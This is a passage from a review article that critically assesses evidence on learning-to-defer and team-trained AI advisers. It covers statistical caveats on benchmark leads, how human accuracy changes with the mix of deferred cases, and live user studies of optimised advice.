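| Mozannar and Sontag, artificial data | 200 new datasets | 95% interval for the average lead | 6.4 points |
| Wilder and colleagues, galaxies and tissue slides | Not stated | t-tests | Average loss lower by 0.03% to 38.9% |
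| Mozannar and colleagues, real labels | 5 splits | Averages only | −0.2 points on average |
| *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* | 1,000 resamples of the test set | 95% interval for the lead | Above zero in every test |
| *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, CIFAR-10H | 5 seeds | Differences between runs with the same seed | Trained system slightly ahead when labels are plentiful |
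| Liu and colleagues, ImageNet with 20 simulated experts | 3 runs | Averages | 6 to 7 points over an older joint loss |
| *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Fashion-MNIST | 36 matched comparisons | Number of wins | Ahead in all 36 |
| *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, CIFAR-10H | 5 runs | Standard deviation | Ahead of a fixed 50% threshold |
| *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* | 11 runs | Standard deviation | Little or none on clean data |

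A standard deviation measures how much individual runs vary, while a standard error measures the uncertainty in their average. With 11 independent runs, the standard error is about 30% of the standard deviation. Error bars that show standard deviations can therefore overlap even when two methods' averages clearly differ.

The new loss won all 36 matched comparisons, which is strong evidence that it suits that task. But the comparisons reuse the same collection of images, so they are weaker evidence about other tasks. Both losses are also for learning to defer, so the comparisons don't measure the gain over a model trained for accuracy.

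*No Need for Learning to Defer?* compares its untrained rule with a trained deferral system as the number of human labels varies from 2,000 to 50,000. The comparison matches runs by seed, which removes some of the variation that both systems share. The trained system's small advantage with plentiful labels disappeared as labels became scarce.

The largest leads in the table come mostly from artificial data or simulated experts. Researchers can also measure those leads more precisely, because they can generate as many new datasets as they want, which isn't possible with a panel of pathologists.

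The CAMELYON16 tissue-slide test had only 127 slides, so one slide is worth 0.8 points of accuracy. Wilder and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the system that treats the human's answer as final. For the value-of-asking system, some differences were not significant. With 20-unit networks, and again when a missed cancer counted double, even the largest difference reached only p < 0.15. If the two training methods were equally good, a difference that large could arise by chance up to about 15% of the time. The researchers selected the largest difference from several query costs, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value indicates.

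### How choices can inflate a lead

Picking the best of several noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. If five versions of a system are equally accurate and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the best score will average about 1.2 points above their true accuracy. Wilder and colleagues selected the best joint model for each query cost, which could have inflated their results in this way, though similar models tend to make similar errors, which would reduce the effect.

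Choosing a version on separate validation data avoids this inflation, but the choice can still be noisy. For COMPAS, Mozannar and colleagues trained for 300 rounds and kept the version that did best on about 100 validation defendants. A score on 100 defendants has a standard error of 4.7 points, so luck could easily determine which version they kept. The unequal tuning described earlier can also produce a real improvement on the test set, but that improvement may come from the extra tuning rather than the loss function.

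The choice of coverage matters too. Papers often plot a system's accuracy at different deferral cutoffs. Comparing the highest point on each curve is unreliable if the curves come from the test data, because each peak is the best of many noisy scores.

Later tests by Palomba and colleagues can be used to check how much such a choice can favor team training. They ran five team-trained methods and both confidence rules on five datasets, with one split each, and set the cutoffs on validation data to give a range of coverages. The table shows the highest test score each group of methods reached at any coverage.

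| Dataset | Best team-trained score | Best confidence-rule score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90.0% | 85.3% | +4.7 |
| CIFAR-10H | 97.6% | 97.8% | −0.2 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 85.3% | 85.6% | −0.3 |
| Hate Speech | 93.0% | 92.8% | +0.2 |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 90.2% | 90.0% | +0.2 |

Comparing the best of five team-training methods with the best of two confidence rules should favor team training. Yet its average lead on the four real datasets is almost zero. The tests reuse much of the 2023 code and data, so they aren't fully independent, but they show the same contrast between synthetic data and real labels.

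A reported gain can also come from a weak baseline. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* kept its baseline's confidence cutoff fixed at 50%, although its noisy experts were each right only 43% to 45% of the time. A baseline with a tuned cutoff would have been a harder test.

A paper that runs many tests will usually find some significant results by chance. Palomba and colleagues ran 665 tests, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 665 to get 0.000075. This correction guards well against false alarms but can also hide real effects. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* makes no such correction and acknowledges that several of its borderline results would lose significance with one.

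### What can be measured in a working system?

In a working deferral system, the human answers only the deferred cases, so the records lack human answers for the rest. Palomba and colleagues use methods from causal inference to work out what can be learned from these records. For each case, they consider whether the model would be right and whether the human would be right. The effect of deferring the case is the difference between the two.

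**When the model's answers are available for every case**, the calculation is simple. A social media company can run its filter on the posts it sends to moderators, then compare the filter's accuracy with the moderators' on those posts. The overall gain is

team accuracy − model accuracy = share deferred × human's lead on deferred cases

The human's 29.5-point lead on a tenth of the Hate Speech tweets raised overall accuracy by only about 3 points, from 87.8% to 90.8%.

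A large human lead over the model on deferred cases can also be a sign of a bad model. On the X-rays, the human led one team-trained model by 88.7 points on the cases it deferred at its highest coverage setting. But that model alone was right on only 51.2% of X-rays, and the team on 63.2%. With another team-trained system at the same setting, the human led by 17.9 points, but the team was right on 85.0%.

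On Galaxy Zoo, deferring about 20% of images to the human raised the best system's accuracy from 84.3% to 85.6%, but this gain wasn't significant after the correction. Deferring more than about 30% made the results worse, because the human was less accurate than the model on the deferred images.

Palomba and colleagues also compared male and female patients on the X-rays. When the best system deferred about 20% of cases, the human's lead was 26.2 points for men and 14.5 for women. Only the result for men passed the corrected threshold, and the researchers concluded that deferral benefited men but not women. But a rough calculation from their p-values puts the standard error of the 11.7-point difference at about 7 points. If deferral helped both groups equally, a difference that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so the data don't establish that deferral helped men more.

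**When each case has an answer from only the model or only the human**, researchers have to rely on the comparison at the deferral cutoff described earlier, called a regression discontinuity. If a hospital's model is right on 80% of cases just below the cutoff and its doctors are right on 88% of those just above it, deferring borderline cases raises accuracy on them by about 8 percentage points. The hospital should then consider deferring slightly more, because the difference should be close to zero at the best cutoff.

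This estimate provides little information about cases far from the cutoff. It worked as expected on synthetic data, where the estimated effect was −35.6 points when the system deferred too much, +48.5 points when it deferred too little, and not significant near the best coverage.

Most of the estimates on real data were not significant, partly because few test cases lay near the cutoff. An exception was a gain of 34.8 points on Hate Speech, at the cutoff that deferred a tenth of the tweets. This estimate is probably too high, because if the deferral rule ranks tweets well, the human's lead should be smaller at the cutoff than across all the deferred tweets, where it was 29.5 points. Estimates that pass a strict significance threshold in a small sample also tend to be too high.

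Palomba and colleagues checked the method by looking for jumps in accuracy at false cutoffs, where no cases switched between the model and the human. They found significant jumps on Galaxy Zoo, so those estimates are unreliable. Many Galaxy Zoo images had almost the same deferral score, and a tiny change in score could accompany a large change in accuracy.

Sometimes the true answer is also missing. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Its study of predicting neurological recovery uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcomes are certain. For the others, it relies on experts' judgments of what would have happened under different treatment.

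When a model advises people, its effect depends on how they respond, which isn't known for a new model. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses data from a randomised trial to estimate the effect of a model that the trial didn't include. The paper gives a range for the effect instead of a single figure because people's trust depends on how well a model seems to perform.

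None of these methods directly measures the gain from team training. Palomba and colleagues' framework compares a team with that team's model alone, not with a second team. A team-trained model and an accuracy-trained one may defer different cases, so a hospital using one of them may lack human answers for cases the other would have deferred. To compare the two, the hospital could randomly assign cases to them or have people answer every case that either would defer.

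Even good estimates may not carry over to a new cutoff. The framework assumes that a person's accuracy on one case doesn't depend on which other cases the system defers. Pesenti and colleagues found evidence against this in their galaxy experiment. When one type of galaxy dominated, people were more likely to switch to the wrong answer after a long run of identical answers. A new cutoff changes the mix of deferred cases, so it can also change people's accuracy on them.

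## How do people perform on the cases a model defers to them?

A benchmark that replays a recorded label as the human's decision assumes that a person's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on how the case reached them. Under this assumption, someone who once classified a galaxy correctly would do so again after a model deferred it, regardless of what the screen showed about the model or which galaxies came before. Palomba and colleagues call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and their causal estimates also depend on it.

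The assumption applies to each case separately. People's average accuracy can still differ greatly between deferred cases and all cases, because a deferral rule selects unusual ones. Live studies therefore have to separate the effect of this selection from any change in how people work.

### Different cases or different behaviour?

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) tested deferral with 196 online participants on ImageNet-16H photographs at the second-highest distortion level. Their system used a confidence comparison to defer cases, and it learned where people make mistakes from one recorded answer per image.

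Each participant classified 20 images. One group knew it was receiving deferred images and also saw five images that the AI had already labelled. A second group received deferred images without knowing that a model had picked them, and a third received random images from the test set.

| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1–5) | Confidence in own ability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred images, participants knew | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
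| Deferred images, participants didn't know | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random images | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The 17-point gap between the first and last groups comes mostly from differences between the images, since the rule picked images that people were likely to get right. The model alone was right on 60% of the deferred images and 75.8% of all images. The team scored 80.0%, which implies the system deferred about one image in six. Nobody trained the classifier on a team objective, so this 4.2-point gain over the model alone came from routing.

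Only the comparison between the first two groups shows how people react to knowing about the deferral. The difference was 0.8 points and far from significant. But if the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to +5 points, so the study can't rule out an effect of a few points in either direction.

Hemmer and colleagues explain the higher accuracy and satisfaction partly by people's greater confidence in their own ability. But participants rated their confidence after classifying the images, so doing well on suitable images may have made them confident, rather than the reverse.

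People can also be less accurate on the cases chosen for deferral than on the full set. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people to questions on subjects such as science, factual accuracy and deception. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time and the model, GPT-5-mini, 68.9%. On a subset where the model was least confident, unaided people scored 28.4% and the model 37.7%. Deferring all of those questions to people, as a confidence threshold could do, would have lowered the team's accuracy.

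Whether the AI or the person decides who handles a case may also matter. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that joint performance improved when the AI delegated work to people but not when people delegated work to the AI.

### What people know about the deferral

A deferral system can show a person the case alone or with other information. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested four messages on 198 online participants, who decided whether photographs from an automatic wildlife camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. The system deferred images whose model score fell in a middle range, about 1% of the total.

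Each participant judged 80 deferred images, 20 with each message:

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that the paper gives for pairs of messages.

Knowing about the deferral raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image, and suggest recording response times in future studies. The effect was larger than in the study by Hemmer and colleagues, perhaps because the message changed from image to image, so a deferral notice stood out. The difference could also be due to chance, since 3.5 points lies within the earlier study's margin of error.

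Seeing the model's prediction lowered people's accuracy overall. Showing only the prediction cut accuracy by 8.7 points when the model was wrong but raised it by 5.1 points when the model was right. People already tended to agree with the model on the images it got right, so its correct predictions changed fewer answers.

The size of this harm depends on how often the model is right. Bondi and colleagues chose images so that the model was right on half of them, but it was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred. With that mix, showing the prediction alone would have lowered people's accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model was more accurate than people on the difficult questions, and showing its two most likely answers with explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of that gain came from people adopting correct suggestions.

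Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to carry over to other datasets or to people with different expertise. Two specialists who took the same survey also did better with the deferral notice, but the four messages affected them somewhat differently. A deferral notice can also change the kind of mistake people make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), clinicians missed more necessary treatments after a notice.

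### The mix of cases that reaches the person

Deferral also changes the mix of cases people see. Pesenti and colleagues trained three deferral methods on datasets from which they had removed a growing share of one class. The methods were the 2023 loss from Mozannar and colleagues, the confidence threshold and the confidence comparison, each set to defer 10% of cases. The table shows what share of the deferred cases belonged to the reduced class before and after the removal.

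| Dataset | 2023 loss | Confidence threshold | Confidence comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 51.3% → 89.7% | 53.2% → 91.2% | 45.9% → 67.4% |
| Hate Speech | 47.2% → 92.5% | 47.4% → 91.9% | 50.2% → 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10H | 5.6% → 29.9% | 6.8% → 27.3% | 6.5% → 33.0% |

A model trained on few examples of a class tends to have low confidence on that class, so the rule defers more of those cases. This pattern appears under both confidence rules, so it also occurs with accuracy-trained models.

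The deferred cases become lopsided when a class is rarer in training than in use. If the class is rare in both, deferral can make the mix of classes more even. On the chest X-rays, for example, about 12% to 15% of the deferred images would show collapsed lungs, instead of 3%.

To test how a lopsided mix affects people, Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 online participants and kept the 226 who hadn't left the browser tab more than once. Each classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. The researchers randomly assigned people to batches with 90%, 50% or 10% smooth galaxies, drawn from the same two pools of 135 images. They told participants that a model had deferred these images to a human, but didn't mention the mix.

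| Batch | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures follow from the overall averages. Every difference within a column for one type of galaxy was statistically significant except the one between 72% and 79%.

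These results contradict the assumption that people's accuracy is fixed. If people had kept their accuracy from the even batch, they would have scored about 73% on the mostly smooth batch and 77% on the mostly non-smooth one. They scored 65% and 66%, which is 8 and 11 points lower.

People didn't become much worse at telling the galaxies apart. Average accuracy, with both types weighted equally, was 74%, 75% and 72% in the three batches. But how readily they gave each answer did change. The figures imply that participants called 57% of galaxies smooth when 90% were, and 39% when 10% were. Their answers stayed much closer to an even split than the galaxies did, so most of their extra mistakes were on the common type.

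### Why did people give the rare answer too often?

Pesenti and colleagues suggest the test-taker's effect as an explanation, named after students who doubt a correct answer because they have just chosen the same letter several times in a row. Someone who expects a mix of galaxies may become suspicious after six smooth ones and call the seventh non-smooth.

As evidence, they looked at every point where a participant switched to a different answer. In the lopsided batches, the odds that the switch was correct fell by about 8% (mostly smooth) or 5% (mostly non-smooth) with each additional identical answer before it. The odds did not fall this way in the even batch.

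This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the same pattern would arise if people judged each galaxy independently. With the accuracies in the table, "smooth" answers in the mostly smooth batch are right 98% of the time and "non-smooth" answers only 20%. A long run usually consists of "smooth" answers, so the switch that ends it is usually to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong. If judgments were independent, switches would be right about 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after a run of five. People clearly tend to overuse the rare answer, but the analysis of runs doesn't establish that the runs caused this.

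Another possible cause is prevalence-induced concept change, in which people broaden their idea of a category when its members become rare. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment in which people began to call purplish dots blue once blue dots became rare. This effect would also make people call more galaxies non-smooth when non-smooth ones are scarce, but Pesenti and colleagues didn't test for it.

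Research on visual search usually finds the opposite error, with people missing rare targets such as weapons in luggage scans. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Their willingness fell more when they learned after each trial whether they had been right.

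Feedback may therefore determine which way people err. In the skin-lesion study *How one block of trials influences the next*, people who received feedback became more reluctant to report a rare type of lesion. Without feedback, that reluctance disappeared and may have reversed slightly. Pesenti and colleagues gave no feedback, so their result fits this pattern. Doctors who get feedback from biopsy results might instead miss rare cases.

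### How far do the galaxy results apply?

The participants in the galaxy study were members of the public, and specialists might react differently. Caruso and colleagues describe a study in which experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. Both groups became more reluctant to report cancerous cells when these were rare and they got feedback, but neither group's willingness changed reliably without feedback. Expertise therefore doesn't remove the effect of how common each kind of case is, but experts who get no feedback may not overuse the rare answer as the galaxy participants did.

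The images were also unusually clean. Besides dropping galaxies on which the original volunteers often disagreed, the researchers removed images with poor quality or unusual viewing angles, and galaxies seen edge-on. A real deferral system would pass many such images to people. With less visible evidence, people might rely more on what they expect to see, though the study can't show whether they do.

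Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the session took about 10 minutes and accuracy didn't change between the first, second and third sets of 50 images. A working day is much longer, though. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of cancer-free mammograms they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper proposes a remedy that takes account of whether the expert's recent answers were right, but the researchers tested it only on simulated experts.

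Every participant saw images deferred by the same team-trained system, and no comparable group saw the images that an accuracy-trained model would have deferred. The study therefore shows that people's accuracy depends on the mix of images, but it doesn't show whether team training makes that mix better or worse.

### When a fall in human accuracy cancels a benchmark lead

A change in human accuracy affects the team only on deferred cases:

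change in team accuracy = (1 − coverage) × change in human accuracy on deferred cases

Suppose a team-trained system scores 93% accuracy on a benchmark with recorded labels, and an accuracy-trained one scores 92%. The team-trained model decides 80% of the cases and is right on 95% of them, while the human is right on 85% of the rest, so the team scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 85% = 93%. If the human is right on only 80% of the deferred cases in live use, the team scores 76% + 16% = 92%, the same as the accuracy-trained system.

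| Coverage | Team's loss if human accuracy falls 5 points | Fall in human accuracy that cancels a one-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25 points | 20 points |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 5 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 2.5 |

If a model deferred 10% of cases, the falls of 8 and 11 points in the galaxy study would lower team performance by 0.8 to 1.1 points, about as much as the biggest gaps between the 2023 loss and the better confidence rule on real labels. The 3.5 points that people gained from a deferral notice in the wildlife study would raise team performance by only 0.035 points if the model deferred 1% of images.

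The example assumes that human accuracy falls only in the team-trained system. If both systems defer 20% of cases and human accuracy on those cases falls by 5 points in each, both teams lose one point and the team-trained system keeps its lead. This could easily happen on the altered Galaxy Zoo data, where the 2023 loss and the confidence threshold deferred nearly the same mix of cases. The confidence comparison deferred a more even mix, so people working with it might lose less accuracy.

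The lead also shrinks if the team-trained system defers more often. In the 2020 CIFAR-100 test, for example, the jointly trained system led by 2.4 points but deferred 38% of images, compared with 20% for the other system. If the expert were 5 points less accurate on deferred images in both systems, the jointly trained team would lose 1.9 points and the other team 1.0, reducing the lead to 1.5.

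## Have advisers trained for team performance helped real decision-makers?

A team-trained adviser can help only if people respond to its advice roughly as its developer expected. Bansal and colleagues assumed a rational, trusting user and never tested that assumption with real people. In the clearest later test, people were 7 percentage points more accurate with a team-trained model than with one trained for its own accuracy. Most other studies with real participants kept the model fixed and optimised what people saw or could choose, so their gains aren't evidence about retraining.

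### A model trained for the photographs people find hard

Mahmood and colleagues asked 130 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to classify photographs of five everyday objects and five dog breeds. Each worker saw 18 photographs with recommendations from one of two models, assigned at random. One model was trained for accuracy. The other had the same architecture, but its training gave more weight to photographs on which people were less confident. The researchers used agreement among workers in a pilot study as a proxy for confidence.

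The table shows the percentage of right answers. The figures for people alone come from the pilot, which used different photographs from the same collection.

| Photographs | People alone | Accuracy-trained model alone | Team-trained model alone | People with accuracy-trained model | People with team-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66 | 73 | 67 | 68 | 75 |
| Objects | 86 | 86 | 63 | 82 | 86 |
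| Dogs | 46 | 61 | 71 | 55 | 64 |
| People more confident | 72 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 85 |
| People less confident | 47 | 61 | 70 | 57 | 65 |

The overall difference between the two teams, 75% against 68%, was significant (p < 0.001). Assuming equal group sizes and independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 3 to 11 points. Answers from the same worker aren't fully independent, so the real interval is probably a little wider.

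The gain looks smaller when compared with the accuracy-trained model working alone. Workers who used that model scored 5 points below what it scored alone, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Workers who used the team-trained model scored 2 points above the accuracy-trained model alone, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

Like Amin and colleagues, the researchers used deliberately weakened models and stopped training at 65% accuracy. In simulations with other stopping points, the team-trained model still helped more than the accuracy-trained one, but the size of the gain varied.

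### Where the seven points came from

About two-thirds of the gain came from photographs that people were less confident about, which is where the training was meant to help. On these photographs, the team-trained model was 9 points more accurate, and the people who used it were 8 points more accurate.

The rest of the gain is harder to explain. On photographs where people were more confident, the team-trained model was 21 points less accurate than the other model, yet its users scored 85%, compared with 81% for the other model's users. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that people avoided being misled by bad advice. That could explain why they did no worse, but not why they did better. Obvious mistakes may have made people more careful, or the difference may be due to chance. The researchers describe the similar 4-point difference on objects as not significant.

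The researchers also simulated college admissions decisions to find out when training for team performance helps most. The gain was largest when the human and the accuracy-trained model were good at the same cases. When their strengths differed, the accuracy-trained model complemented the human without special training. Weighting cases by the human's confidence worked better than weighting them by the human's accuracy, especially when people misjudged their own ability. This makes sense because people decide whether to take advice based on how sure they feel.

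### Simulated people looking at the same photographs

Amin and colleagues later used the same collection of photographs with a simulated human, which allows a rough comparison between simulated and live gains. The simulated team scored 69.1% with an accuracy-trained model, close to the 68% in the live study, and 70.0% with a model trained mainly on the low-confidence photographs. The simulated gain was 0.8 points, compared with 7 points in the live study.

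Part of the gap may come from differences between the models. On its own, the model in the simulation was right on only 61% of photographs, while the one in the live study was right on 65% of the full test set.

The simulated human also loses trust in a model that disagrees with them when they feel confident. We can apply this rule to the live study by treating objects as the confident cases and dogs as the less confident ones. If errors were independent, the accuracy-trained model would have agreed with people on about 74% of the objects and the team-trained model on about 54%. If people had accepted advice about dogs at those rates, switching to the team-trained model would have raised their accuracy on dogs from about 57% to just under 60%. The real workers' accuracy rose from 55% to 64%.

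The workers therefore seem to have kept using the advice on dogs despite the model's mistakes on objects. But they saw only 18 photographs each and may not have had time to lose trust in the model. Someone who used the same adviser every day for months might react more like the simulated human.

Amin and colleagues didn't test their pair of specialist models with real people.

### Training an adviser on people's responses

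In *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) included people in the training process. Their system showed people its output, learned to predict the decisions they made from it, and adjusted the output to improve those decisions. It then repeated the process with new responses.

In the first test, 12 computer science students looked at flat pictures of three-dimensional point clouds and judged whether each cloud formed an X or an O. The system learned which angle to show. The students' accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth (p < 0.01), which implies a 95% confidence interval for the gain no wider than about 7 to 39 points. They received no feedback on their answers, but practice may still have contributed, because no control group saw unimproved pictures throughout. The students also struggled with some angles from which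 a classifier could identify every shape.

The second test included a comparison with an adviser trained for accuracy. Mechanical Turk workers decided whether to approve loan applications, using data on past loans. Some also saw a computer-generated face whose expression depended on the application. The researchers explained that the face represented an algorithmic assistant, not the applicant.

| Advice | Accuracy |
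|---|---|
| None | 57.5% |
| Face, after six rounds of training | 69% |
| Ordinary prediction from a model | about 70% |
| Model alone | 73% |

The faces raised accuracy by 11.5 points over no advice, but ordinary predictions worked just as well. The published significance test compares four groups at once (p < 0.03), so it doesn't give a confidence interval for the difference between faces and predictions. Hilgard and colleagues expected non-experts to do best by following an accurate model, so they hadn't aimed for the faces to beat predictions.

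One experiment used simulated doctors who knew something the model didn't, which was how long a patient had waited before coming to the emergency room. This waiting time affected the patient's risk. An accuracy-trained model used race and income as partial substitutes for it, so a doctor who added the waiting time to the model's score counted some of the same risk twice. The team-trained model could avoid this by ignoring race and income. Accuracy rose from 67% to 100% for doctors who always added the waiting time and stayed at 89% for doctors who never did.

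*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) tested a similar idea with real people in a preregistered online hiring game. The algorithm had each applicant's personality type, while the participant saw the role the applicant would fill. Participants made better decisions with recommendations designed to complement their own information than with recommendations based on the algorithm's best predictions. With the complementary recommendations, they also did better than people deciding alone or the algorithm alone.

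This is good evidence that the most accurate recommendation isn't always the most useful. But the game was a favourable setting because the researchers knew exactly what information each side had. A hospital would first have to find out what its doctors know that the model doesn't.

### Changing the confidence that people see

A developer can change how confident a model appears without changing its answers. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used responses from 246 people to predict how someone would revise an answer after seeing advice. They then chose a formula for exaggerating the advice's confidence so that the predicted final answers would improve.

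The researchers tested the formula on four tasks, including dating a painting and detecting sarcasm in an online comment. Each participant answered 32 two-option questions and could revise each answer after seeing the advice. Participants were randomly assigned to see the original confidence or the exaggerated version. The researchers recruited 50 Americans for each of the four tasks and 50 British people for each of two of them.

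Among the British participants, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 5.2 points overall, with gains of 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on photographs of cities. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points, the 95% interval for the overall gain would run from roughly 1 to 9 points. The accuracy gain was also significant when the researchers combined the American and British data (p = 0.009).

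The simulation predicted a gain of 1.9 points from advice that was 79% accurate and 3.1 points from advice that was 85% accurate. The advice in the British test was 89% accurate, so the fairer comparison is with a predicted gain of 3 points or more, and the live result is compatible with that.

The advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, not a model's output. It was 5 to 26 points more accurate than individuals on the four tasks, so people benefited from accepting more of it. The original American participants, for example, scored 75.5% on classifying paintings after seeing advice that was right 90% of the time. Exaggerated confidence could do harm if the adviser were less accurate than the person. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users, and they don't propose it for practical use.

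*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested a different adjustment with 703 people who played an online card game. The researchers changed the model's confidence scores to account for how confident the players were in their own judgments, and the players then made better decisions.

How well an adviser's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones can matter more than its accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) randomly assigned 110 people to five AI advisers. Four advisers were right 66% of the time but differed in how informative their confidence was. People's final accuracy with these four ranged from 67% to 78%, and was higher when the confidence was more informative. The fifth adviser was right only 55% of the time, yet people who used it also reached 78%, which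 was 11 points higher (95% interval about 7 to 15) than the group with the least helpful 66% adviser. A less accurate adviser can therefore produce a better team, although this study didn't test a way of training one.

Developers can also adjust the explanations that accompany AI recommendations. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) did this using a model of people's responses. The adjusted explanations improved decisions in most of the tasks, but the same method could also make people's decisions more biased against a particular group.

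### Limiting the choices

Conformal prediction produces sets of plausible answers, which can also serve as shortlists for people to choose from. A shorter list makes the choice easier but is more likely to leave out the right answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested such lists on ImageNet-16H photographs with 2,751 people recruited through Prolific, who gave 194,407 answers. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier, which stayed fixed throughout, 84.8%.

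The researchers compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the list, with a lenient version that let them pick something else. People were consistently more accurate with the strict version across the useful range of list lengths, even though it guarantees a mistake whenever the right answer is missing from the list. People using the lenient version probably rejected lists that contained the right answer more often than they found the right answer outside the list.

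The study also shows the risk of tuning a system on a simulated human. An earlier method set the length of the lists using a simple mathematical model of human choice. People were more accurate when Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez instead learned the setting from participants' answers.

Advice that raises average accuracy can still make some decisions worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines cases where someone would have been right alone but got the answer wrong because of the system's list of possible answers. Data from two human studies showed a trade-off between avoiding this harm and raising average accuracy. The paper's method lets a developer limit how often the harm occurs.

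*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI agent that narrowed players' available actions in a wildfire-control game and let them choose among those that remained. The study had 1,600 participants. Players with this help did about 30% better than players without it, and more than 2% better than the agent alone. The agent alone was already much better than unaided players, so most of the 30% reflects access to a strong agent. The 2% gain over the agent is better evidence that human choices added something.

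### Choosing when and how to advise

An adviser can also stay silent when its advice is unlikely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports a large experiment in which people made significantly better decisions with selective advice than with constant advice. They also responded more positively to the advice they received. This supports the idea behind TeamRules, which gained much of its simulated advantage by withholding advice. It also shows that a developer can get such a benefit without retraining the model.

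*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that helps people choose exercise prescriptions for fictional patients. The system chooses among four kinds of help, including a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and help on request. It learned from the decisions of 142 people which kind to offer, depending on the case, the AI's uncertainty and how much the person enjoys effortful thinking.

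The researchers then tested the system live in two experiments, one with 316 people and one with 964. In both, people made significantly more accurate decisions with the version optimised for accuracy than with the other kinds of support. According to Harvard's engineering school, the human-AI team outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone in many cases.

Buçinca and colleagues had less success when they optimised the system to help people learn the task. That version taught people more than the version optimised for accuracy only in the first experiment, and only among people who enjoy effortful thinking less than others do. The researchers think this is partly because none of the available kinds of help reliably improves learning.

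### How do these gains compare with the average team?

The baseline for judging advisers trained for team performance is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams outperformed people working alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23). MIT Sloan (2024) notes that teams often fell short on decision tasks and showed more promise on creative ones. Teams also tended to do better when the human was more accurate than the AI.

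The studies of optimised advice mostly had neither advantage, since they used decision tasks and the adviser was often more accurate than the person. In the photograph study, workers who used the accuracy-trained model fit the average pattern, doing slightly better than people alone but worse than the model alone.

The photograph study's results can be roughly converted to the same scale, Hedges' g. Each worker had 18 photographs, so chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of at least 11 points. If the actual standard deviation was 11 to 14 points, the 7-point gain from team training is about 0.5 to 0.6 on this scale, nearly as large as the average benefit of having AI help. Compared with the accuracy-trained model alone, workers scored about 0.4 lower when they used that model and 0.1 to 0.2 higher when they used the team-trained one.

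In the hiring game, the wildfire game and the exercise study, human-AI teams beat both the human alone and the AI alone. The wildfire and exercise studies got this result without retraining the underlying AI, and the hiring game got it by changing the recommendations. A developer whose adviser isn't helping people could therefore try changing how it presents advice before retraining it.

### Simulated gains against live gains

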